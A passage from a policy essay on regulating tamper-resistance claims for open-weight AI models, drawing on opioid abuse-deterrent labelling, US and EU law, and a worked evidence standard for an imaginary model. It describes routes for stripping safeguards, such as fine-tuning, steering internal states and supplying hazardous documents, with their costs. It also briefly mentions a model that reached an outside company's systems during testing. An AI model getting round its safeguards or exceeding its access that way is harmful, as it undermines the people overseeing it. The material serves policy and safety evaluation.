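w is the share of blocked users who switch, h_s is the average harm per user of the substitute, and h_p is the average harm per user of the original product. At these death rates, the break-even share is 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 30%. The 23% who moved to heroin in Cicero and Ellis's interviews is not far below that. The comparison is rough because people who injected OxyContin were probably at greater risk than the average recreational user, and people new to heroin may be at greater risk than the average heroin user.

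A label saying that abuse of OxyContin had fallen would be true whether 5% or 50% of the people blocked from abusing it had moved to heroin. FDA's wording describes the product, but a doctor or legislator might reasonably read it as a statement about public health.

### Marginal risk

People debating open-weight models usually account for substitutes by considering marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and Thinking Machines Lab used it to conclude that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

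The argument for comparing a new model with those already available is that withholding it does little good if people can download an equally useful one. But each release raises that baseline. If ten successive models each raise total harm by 5%, the total grows by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date would show the accumulated increase.

When Purdue reformulated OxyContin, it took the old version off the market, so people who depended on it had to do something else. But a developer that releases a protected model leaves earlier models available. The protection can limit how much harm the new model adds, but it does not reduce the harm people already do with earlier ones.

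With AI models, the substitute is also usually less dangerous than the original. Heroin was more than three times as deadly as recreational painkiller use on Evans and colleagues' figures, but someone who can't strip the protection from a new model will often fall back on an older or weaker one, which should help them less. In the inequality, h_s is then smaller than h_p, so the protection reduces harm even if every blocked user switches.

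This doesn't always hold. A blocked user might instead try to talk a closed model into helping, and the best closed models are more capable than any open one. This is riskier for the user, because the company can monitor requests and close accounts. A stronger model may also make no difference to the harm. People can already make abusive images with altered versions of existing image generators, so protecting a better generator may prevent very little harm.

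### What people could use instead in late 2026

An open-weight model protected only by refusal training counts as an unprotected alternative here, because people can train the refusals away. In December 2026, people looking for an alternative can download capable models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling and Amazon's Ergo. DeepSeek V4 Pro's low FORTRESS score suggests that some of these models need little tampering.

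The best open-weight models are estimated to lag the best closed ones by six to twelve months, which roughly limits how long a protection can be useful. If a developer released a protected open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, people who couldn't break the protection would have to wait about that long for an unprotected equivalent. Export controls on chips might lengthen the wait by slowing some of the developers who would release one.

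Most open-weight releases have a much smaller lead, or none. If a protected model only matches the best open-weight models, unprotected rivals are already available when it comes out, so blocking its misuse would change little. The lead that matters is in the particular harmful skill, and it may differ from the lead in general ability. A rival already roughly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, so even perfect protection on gpt-oss would have kept little biological help from people willing to use that rival.

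### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people use AI models for fraud. Each would steal an average of $1,500 a year with a new model stripped of its protection. The protection stops 80% of them from getting a stripped copy, and those 800 use the best unprotected alternative instead. The table shows how the total stolen per year depends on how much each of the 800 could steal with that alternative.

| Stolen per person with the alternative | No release | New model, unprotected | New model, protected | Prevented by the protection |
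|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 | $540,000 | $960,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 | $400,000 |
| $1,450 | $1,450,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,460,000 | $40,000 |

In the middle row, 200 people steal $1,500 each and 800 steal $1,000 each, for a total of $1.1 million in fraud. That is $400,000 less than with an unprotected release, but $100,000 more than if the developer had released nothing.

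Let N be the number of people, s the share whom the protection stops, p the harm each does with the stripped model, and u the harm each does with the alternative. Then:

**harm prevented by the protection = N × s × (p − u)**

**marginal harm of the protected release = N × (1 − s) × (p − u)**

Both depend on the gap, p − u. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully say that its protection stopped 80% of would-be misusers, but the protection cuts fraud by 64% in the first case and by less than 3% in the last.

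Marginal risk can mislead in the opposite direction. The protected release adds $240,000 of fraud in the first case and only $10,000 in the last, so the last release looks the safest by that measure. Its marginal risk is low because the alternative is already almost as harmful, and even without protection the release would have added only $50,000. To show that its protection works, a developer that reports a low marginal risk would also have to report how much harm the model would have added without the protection.

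The example assumes that the 80% figure lasts. If one of the 200 successful tamperers published a working copy, the other 800 could use it too, and the total would return to $1.5 million.

The gap would also shrink as unprotected models improved. Suppose that in the middle case it closed steadily over nine months. The protection would prevent fraud at a rate that fell from $400,000 a year to zero, for a total of about $150,000. If breaking the protection stayed too expensive for 18 months, it would prevent no fraud in the second nine months, even though a claim that the model resisted tampering would still be accurate.

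How long the gap lasts depends partly on what other developers do. Zhang and Guth note that until 2016 Purdue was the only company making abuse-deterrent oxycodone pills, while most of the oxycodone on sale could still be crushed. They conclude that restricting one product achieves less when people can easily switch to another. A developer that protects its model while its rivals do not is in much the same position as Purdue. If the rivals also protected their next models, people who failed to break one could switch only to older, weaker models, and each developer's protection would prevent more harm.

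## Which laws reach claims about AI models

FDA could refuse Endo a deterrence claim for Opana ER because no company can sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval. The developer of an open-weight model needs no general approval to publish it there. Some laws limit what the developer may claim about the model, but most can be enforced only after the developer has made the claim.

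### Why FDA can control a drug's label

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that applies to sell a new drug must submit the proposed label with its evidence. FDA must reject the application if the label is "false or misleading in any particular".

An approved drug with a false or misleading label counts as misbranded, and selling it is a crime. A label can mislead by leaving something out. Prosecutors can bring a misdemeanour charge without proving intent, or a felony charge if the company meant to defraud or mislead.

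In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of the original OxyContin tablet. It admitted that some employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less subject to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue had trained sales staff to say that the oxycodone was hard to extract for injection, although its own study had found that a drug abuser could extract about 68% of it from a tablet. The company and three executives agreed to pay more than $600 million.

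An AI developer that omitted a failed tampering test from its model card would be doing something similar. But no US law makes it illegal to distribute a model because its card is misleading.

### Advertising claims need evidence

The broadest US law on claims about AI models is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1984, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a written policy that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who claims a particular level of proof must have at least that much.

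The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing.

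The same reasoning could cover an unsupported claim that a model resists fine-tuning, but there are several obstacles. One is that a deceptive claim has to be material, meaning likely to affect what customers do. A customer who wants a model for writing code may not care whether a stranger can remove its refusals, and the people that stranger might harm are not customers. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would help it here.

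The FTC also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, so it probably couldn't act on the Arc Institute's announcement about Evo 2, which omitted the scientists' warning about further training. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception case, though it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it. The rule requires a company to hold its evidence but not to publish it, so Thinking Machines Lab could satisfy the FTC with the test results it left out of Inkling's model card without showing them to the card's readers.

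The FTC can more easily pursue a company for a false claim than for its customers' misuse of a product. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That order was based on what people might do with the tool.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed more directly at AI developers. It bars a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its most powerful models pose or how it manages that risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

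The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A claim that fine-tuning won't restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons would probably count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but a claim that nobody can retrain the model to write fraudulent emails usually would not.

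SB 53 covers open weights because it defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". By release, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a model card. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Large developers don't have to run a tampering test, but they must describe how they review their safeguards before release.

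One exclusion is relevant to developers' marginal-risk argument. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same answer.

Many of the models in research on tamper resistance are too small for the law, which applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the *Deep Ignorance* models needed about 2 × 10²² (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion), less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. Evo 2 might not qualify at any size, because the law covers models "designed for generality of output".

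The ban covers more developers than the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state attorney general can sue. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for good faith, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, because outsiders can repeat a tampering test on the released model if the developer describes the test precisely, though a vague claim is harder to disprove.

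A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reporting rules limit this for large developers, which must summarise their assessments, but smaller developers can more easily avoid the subject.

### New York and the threat of a federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act restricts false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York requires developers to report serious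 incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The main difference for claims about open weights may eventually come from an office that New York is setting up within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules, so it could ask for the results of tampering tests without new legislation, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

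The federal government could still override both laws. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes a valid federal law or a court ruling.

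A House draft from June proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models and giving AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The patchwork of state laws remained in early December, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects it to outlast the midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.

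### The EU names fine-tuning as a threat

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more of developers before release. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Developers must test these models adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

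Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the Act's paperwork if they publish the weights and basic information about the model. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release the model, and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so a signatory still has to argue that its tests were hard enough. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning only when it explains how to count computing power.

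These duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the duties with fines from August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

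Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will seldom take on the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties generally pass to a modifier only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Removing refusals takes far less, as the tests of TAR and similar defences showed.

| Law | Claims it reaches | Developers it covers |
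|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Misleading claims likely to affect customers' decisions | Mostly for-profit companies |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and its management | Those training general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Same computing threshold |
| EU AI Act | Information in required documents and replies to the Commission | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for systemic risk |

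### The federal review and the White House accord

The US government reviews some models before release, but apparently not open-weight ones. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of early access. The framework covers models based on a classified test of their hacking ability, according to Gao Ya (2026) of the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval.

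In August, three unnamed people familiar with the White House's framework for vetting AI models said it would not apply to open-weight models. Two people who attended a White House meeting said officials had told companies the same, at least for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported both accounts in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption is hard to confirm because the White House has kept the framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to publish it.

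The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a separate set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they have since agreed:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
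- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments covers what a company tells the public about released weights. An auditor could check such claims if a company asked it to, but the auditors have no deadline. Thinking Machines Lab and Amazon, which both released open-weight models in 2026, are not among the six. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

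### Should reviews include open-weight models?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from the same testing.

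Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers, correctly, that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, but this doesn't show that testing removable safeguards does much good. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result matters more for an open model because nobody can recall the model after its release.

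The case for exempting models well behind the frontier is stronger. If a review has already covered a more capable closed model, repeating it for every weaker open one would take up small developers' time and might reveal little. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also argue that open models increase competition and help people defend against hackers. These arguments support a capability threshold better than they support a blanket exemption, which would let even the most capable open-weight models escape review.

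### Regulating the claim or the weights

The First Amendment leaves the US government freer to regulate claims about a model than to decide whether a developer may publish it. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A law against falsely advertising a model as tamper-resistant would therefore likely survive a First Amendment challenge.

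A claim that is only potentially misleading is harder to ban. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court told the FDA to consider disclaimers before prohibiting certain health claims for dietary supplements. A regulator might likewise have to let a developer write "resists misuse" if the developer added that it had not tested the model against fine-tuning. Courts would also have to decide which documents are commercial speech. Inkling's model card describes a product its maker wants customers to build on, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* paper is scientific research, which has much stronger protection.

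A licence to publish weights raises a different problem, because the government would be stopping publication in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech at all:

- Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines, while people use source code to express ideas to each other.
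- Another article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models are a form of "pure speech", so that courts should apply their strictest test.
- *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These might resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. A rule limited to false claims avoids most of this dispute, but it would let a developer publish a dangerous model as long as its model card is accurate.

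### Developers abroad and hosting sites

The US government can act quickly against a model that stays on an American company's computers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department could not have cut off access to weights that people had already downloaded. US export rules also generally don't cover technology that has been lawfully published.

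Khawam argues that controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting sites and cloud companies are two candidates. MacCarthy points out that most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would probably deter ordinary businesses, but it would do less to stop someone who has saved a copy of a small model and can run it on a single computer.

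MacCarthy suggests requiring foreign developers to comply with US safety rules if they want to sell in the American market, and also cooperating with China. Trade restrictions imposed for other reasons are a poor substitute. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticises Washington for using its strongest trade and sanctions tools in a dispute that was really about fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Stopping either would not make a Chinese developer's safety claims more accurate.

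False claims are easier to tackle through the companies that repeat them. An American cloud company that advertises a Chinese model as tamper-resistant is making the claim itself, and the FTC can ask for its evidence. A site that only hosts a model card written by the developer is usually not liable for it, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most liability for what others post.

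## A tiered evidence standard for AI models, worked through

Unlike FDA's guidance for opioids, the laws that apply to claims about AI models don't specify which tests justify which words. The standard below illustrates how a rule for open-weight models might specify this, though no regulator or developer uses it. The best-known proposals for an "FDA for AI" start from the agency's approval of new drugs and medical devices, not its rules for abuse-deterrent opioids.

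### Four levels of evidence

| Level | Evidence | Pass rule | Sentence the developer may use | Caveat it must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | Outside testers attack the model by each route and price the cheapest success | The cheapest success by each route claimed costs at least a sum fixed in advance | "In outside tests, restoring [capability] by [routes] cost at least [sum]." | Which routes failed or went untested, and when the claim expires |
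| 2. Comparison | Testers compare the tampered model with the best unprotected model that people can download | The whole 95% confidence interval for any gain over that model lies below a margin fixed in advance | "After tampering, the model scored no more than [margin] above [comparator]." | Scores may not predict harm, and the comparator may itself be dangerous |
| 3. Uplift | People attempt harmless stand-in tasks with the tampered model, the comparator or only the internet | The comparator clearly helps people, and any extra help from the tampered model lies below the margin | "People did not do substantially better with the tampered model than with [comparator]." | The result covers only the tasks and kinds of people tested |
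| 4. Tracking | Independent researchers track altered copies and misuse after release | Misuse is lower than for the comparator by a margin fixed in advance, and other explanations don't account for the gap | "Over [period], people misused this model less than [comparator]." | Private misuse goes uncounted, and people may have switched to other models |

The levels roughly follow FDA's four categories, with test scores in place of blood concentrations. A developer can stop at any level, but may use only the sentences it has evidence for. Before testing starts, the developer must give an outside body a protocol that names the harmful capability, the routes, the comparator and the margins.

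This standard has outsiders run the attacks, because no agency checks a developer's own tests as FDA checks a drug company's. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which examines what AI regulators could learn from FDA, reports that across industries, third-party evaluation has consistently been of higher quality than self-evaluation.

### Testing an invented model

Suppose a company plans to release Larch, an imaginary language model with 70 billion parameters. It filtered hazardous biology out of Larch's pretraining data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company would like to write that Larch "resists misuse", but the standard doesn't allow this because the phrase names neither a capability nor a route. It drafts a narrower claim:

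> Larch is expected to deter people from rewording prompts, altering its internal states, fine-tuning it or supplying documents to get help with hazardous biology.

The protocol defines the capability as a score of 55% on 1,000 unpublished multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. It sets the cost barrier at $90,000. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, the faster of the two rates discussed earlier, a barrier of about $86,000 would still be $10,000 after 18 months (10,000 × 4.2^1.5).

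As released, Larch scores 29%. The testers then try attacks that cost up to $150,000 by each route:

| Route | Cheapest success | Best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording prompts | None | 32% | Pass |
| Altering internal states | None | 35% | Pass |
| Fine-tuning | $140,000 | 58% | Pass |
| Supplying hazardous documents | $400 | 65% | Fail |

The cost of a success covers one complete run of the attack and excludes the testers' failed attempts, because a later attacker may not have to repeat them. Of the $140,000 for fine-tuning, $15,000 pays for computing and $125,000 for finding and checking hazardous text. If someone published a suitable collection of text, the cost would drop to $15,000 and the model would also fail on fine-tuning.

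Larch fails on supplied documents, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did, so the company has to exclude this route from its claim and name it in the caveat.

For the comparison, the testers use their strongest attack, which combines fine-tuning with supplied documents. Larch reaches 67% under this attack, and the best unprotected open-weight model reaches 68% with the same training and documents.

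The protocol allows Larch to exceed the comparator by at most 5 points. Larch scored 1 point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points below to 3 points above, so it passes. With only 250 questions, the same scores would give an interval from about 9 points below to 7 above, and Larch would fail.

Passing this level doesn't show that Larch's protection prevents much harm, since anyone it stops can download the comparator and get about the same help.

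The company also pays for an uplift trial with 300 people, who all receive the same documents. The task completion rate is 36% in the group using tampered Larch, 38% in the group using the comparator, and 20% in the group with only the internet. The interval for the comparator's lead over the internet runs from 6 to 30 points, so the trial can detect uplift. But the interval for Larch against the comparator runs from 15 points below to 11 above, which is too wide for the 5-point margin. With the same completion rates, the company would need about 370 people in each group, or more than 1,000 in total. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory had 153 participants.

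The final label reads:

> In outside tests completed in December 2026, it cost at least $90,000 to restore Larch's knowledge of hazardous biology by rewording prompts, altering the model's internal states or fine-tuning it. Larch readily uses hazardous documents that a user supplies. After the strongest attack tested, Larch scored no more than 5 points above the best unprotected open-weight model. Test scores may not predict harm, and the unprotected model may itself be dangerous. A trial with 300 people was too small to show whether Larch gives people more help than the unprotected model does. There is no evidence yet on misuse after release. The cost figure expires at the end of June 2028, or sooner if anyone publishes a working altered copy or a suitable collection of hazardous text.

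A real label would also name the comparator. This label is much longer than the company's draft and would probably impress customers less. It names the weak route without explaining how to exploit it, much as FDA keeps the details of Category 1 studies off drug labels.

### Where the comparison with pills breaks down

People who abuse a pill mainly harm themselves, while people who misuse a model mostly harm others. The HIV outbreak in Scott County shows, though, that the harm from pill abuse can spread. A doctor can read a drug's label before deciding what to prescribe, but the victim of a fraud has no say in which model the fraudster uses. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes the organisations that buy AI systems from the people the systems are used on.

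A company and its customers gain from a release, while strangers bear much of the risk, so the company has a reason to choose a generous margin. In the Larch example, an outside body should therefore approve the 5-point margin as well as record it.

Drugs also have gatekeepers besides FDA. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors can decline to recommend a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, which gives some protection when the regulator is too lenient. People don't need a prescription to use an open-weight model, and someone looking for a model to misuse may read its caveats as a guide to its weaknesses.

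Copying is a more serious problem for the analogy, because people have to defeat each tablet separately but can all share one altered model. Suppose that six months after Larch's release, someone spends $140,000 fine-tuning it and posts the result online. The company then has to withdraw its claim about fine-tuning, even though the original weights are as hard to alter as before.

If each of N people independently has a probability q of defeating the protection and publishing a working copy, then:

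**chance that at least one copy appears = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

If 50,000 people each have a one in 10,000 probability of defeating a model's protection, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. If a better protection halves each person's probability, the chance is still about 92%. For a pill, halving the probability would cut the expected number of people who defeat it from five to 2.5. A protection that is hard for nearly everyone to defeat may therefore help a good deal in a pill and very little in a model.

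Hossain and colleagues report each model's worst result in TamperBench and its average over the malicious attacks. The average reflects how much searching an attacker might need to do. When attackers can share altered copies, only the first attacker has to search. The average still matters before anyone shares a copy, and for methods that each user has to repeat, such as collecting documents for a particular task.

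### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The standard for Larch covers only the claims its developer makes. A company that made no claim could skip the tests and publish the weights. Many proposals for an FDA for AI would go further and let a regulator block the release.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, companies have a reason to test more than they otherwise would. They also have a reason to behave well, since they will need approval for later products.

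Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug regulation would work for the most advanced AI models. Drug regulators review an identifiable molecule, know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and usually have enough cases to estimate the risks statistically. AI models can cause harms that nobody has thought to test for. People can also change a model after approval, and a regulator that examined the original may never see the altered version. This problem is worst for open-weight models, because the people who alter them don't have to report to anyone.

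The British Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve general-purpose models before release, with a further check on some high-risk applications. The American AI Now Institute, however, thinks FDA's methods fit applications better, because regulators can test a product more easily when they know its purpose. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for the underlying models, and takes no position on whether to create an AI agency.

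For open-weight models, a check on applications alone would miss the people who most need stopping, because someone planning an attack can run the model privately and never submit an application for review. That favours a check before the weights are released, although the harms would still be hard to list in advance. Financial regulators have struggled with this too. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

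FDA's experience is also a reason not to rely on studies after release. The agency often approves drugs using stand-in measures, such as tumour growth, that researchers can observe sooner than deaths. Scores on biology questions serve a similar purpose for models. But companies don't always finish the follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research which found that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 postmarketing commitments five years later. A regulator would have even less leverage over a developer whose weights were already public, so it would do better to make the developer pay for the tracking before release.

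American drug law regulated sellers' claims before it required approval. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government act against products already on sale, but gave it no general power to keep a new drug off the market. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how officials used the law in 1916 to test Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment. They found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators might also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but warn that waiting could be dangerous if a catastrophe came first.

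A standard for claims could be one of those lighter rules, and a registry is another. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report their most capable models to the government before deployment, including test results and whether the models are open. The government would not license the models. A registry would help researchers track misuse, because they would know which models existed and could choose comparators more easily.

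*Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation but recommends pursuing several preparatory steps before applying it to the most advanced models. Recent proposals are more urgent:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026, according to Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.
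- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities, with stronger safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies.

Other proposals keep outside checks but assign them to a different institution. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded overseer of American stockbrokers. Either kind of body could maintain a claims standard if the companies it checked could not change the rules for passing.

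Critics object to giving officials a veto over releases. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that industry could capture a vetting agency, and that the agency could punish companies the government dislikes. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recommends voluntary testing and standards instead, partly because blocking a tool that generates speech may violate the First Amendment. A standard for claims gives officials less power, since they could reject a claim about a model but could not block its release.

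The Cato Institute also argues that informal vetting can be worse than a formal process. It cites the export restriction on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the government imposed without a public standard for what would make them safe. Under a system set up by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons, and companies could challenge their decisions. The same argument supports publishing a claims standard's pass rules and the reason for any refusal.

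### Tiered release

A developer also has choices between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose matching the degree of openness to the evidence of safety. They would let developers publish most models openly but restrict those above agreed risk thresholds:

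| Access | What users can do |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Experiment with the model without receiving its weights |
| Verified access | Download the weights after a check of their credentials |
| Open release | Download the weights without a check |

Özcan and colleagues cite medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers who meet security requirements, as an example of verified access. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. They also want national agencies to collect reports of AI misuse to give governments early warning of problems.

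The company in the example could begin with a sandbox and run its attacks and uplift trial there, so that it learned about the weakness to supplied documents while it could still change the model. Larch might then move to verified access, and to open release only after passing the levels its risk calls for. *Beyond the Binary* leaves the exact thresholds to AI safety institutes and other experts, so someone would still have to decide which levels Larch must pass.

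Moving from a sandbox to verified access is riskier than it looks in the table, because once approved users have the weights, one leak can make them public. A licence may not prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use. Verified access can delay a leak, but developers should grant it only if they could tolerate the weights becoming public.

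### Cost, false assurance and small developers

Testing Larch would be expensive. One successful fine-tuning attack costs $140,000, and testers must also pay for failed attacks and for a trial that proves too small. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies. A claims standard limits this problem because a developer pays to test only the claims it wants to make. Testers can also stop early, as they do in Category 1 studies. They might try the cheap attacks first and find the $400 weakness before spending anything on fine-tuning.

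The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests compulsory industry fees so that regulators can hire outside evaluators who are independent and adequately funded. But the AI Now Institute warns that the fees drug companies pay the FDA have given them leverage over the agency. AI developers would have less leverage if they paid into a common fund and could not choose their evaluators or withhold payment after a bad result.

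A standard could also give false assurance. Customers might see that Larch had passed two levels and assume it was safe, much as nearly half of surveyed prescribers misunderstood the term "abuse-deterrent". Larch's label mentions the open route and the inconclusive trial, but customers could still misread it. A developer should therefore test the wording on likely readers before using it, and avoid reducing the results to a badge or a single grade. If many readers still concluded that nobody could misuse Larch, the wording should fail the test even if every number in it were correct.

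Small developers would find the tests hardest to afford. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests considering lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, along with help complying. Lighter requirements make sense for a closed service, where fewer users usually means less harm. They work less well for open weights, because a company with ten employees can publish a model that millions of people copy.

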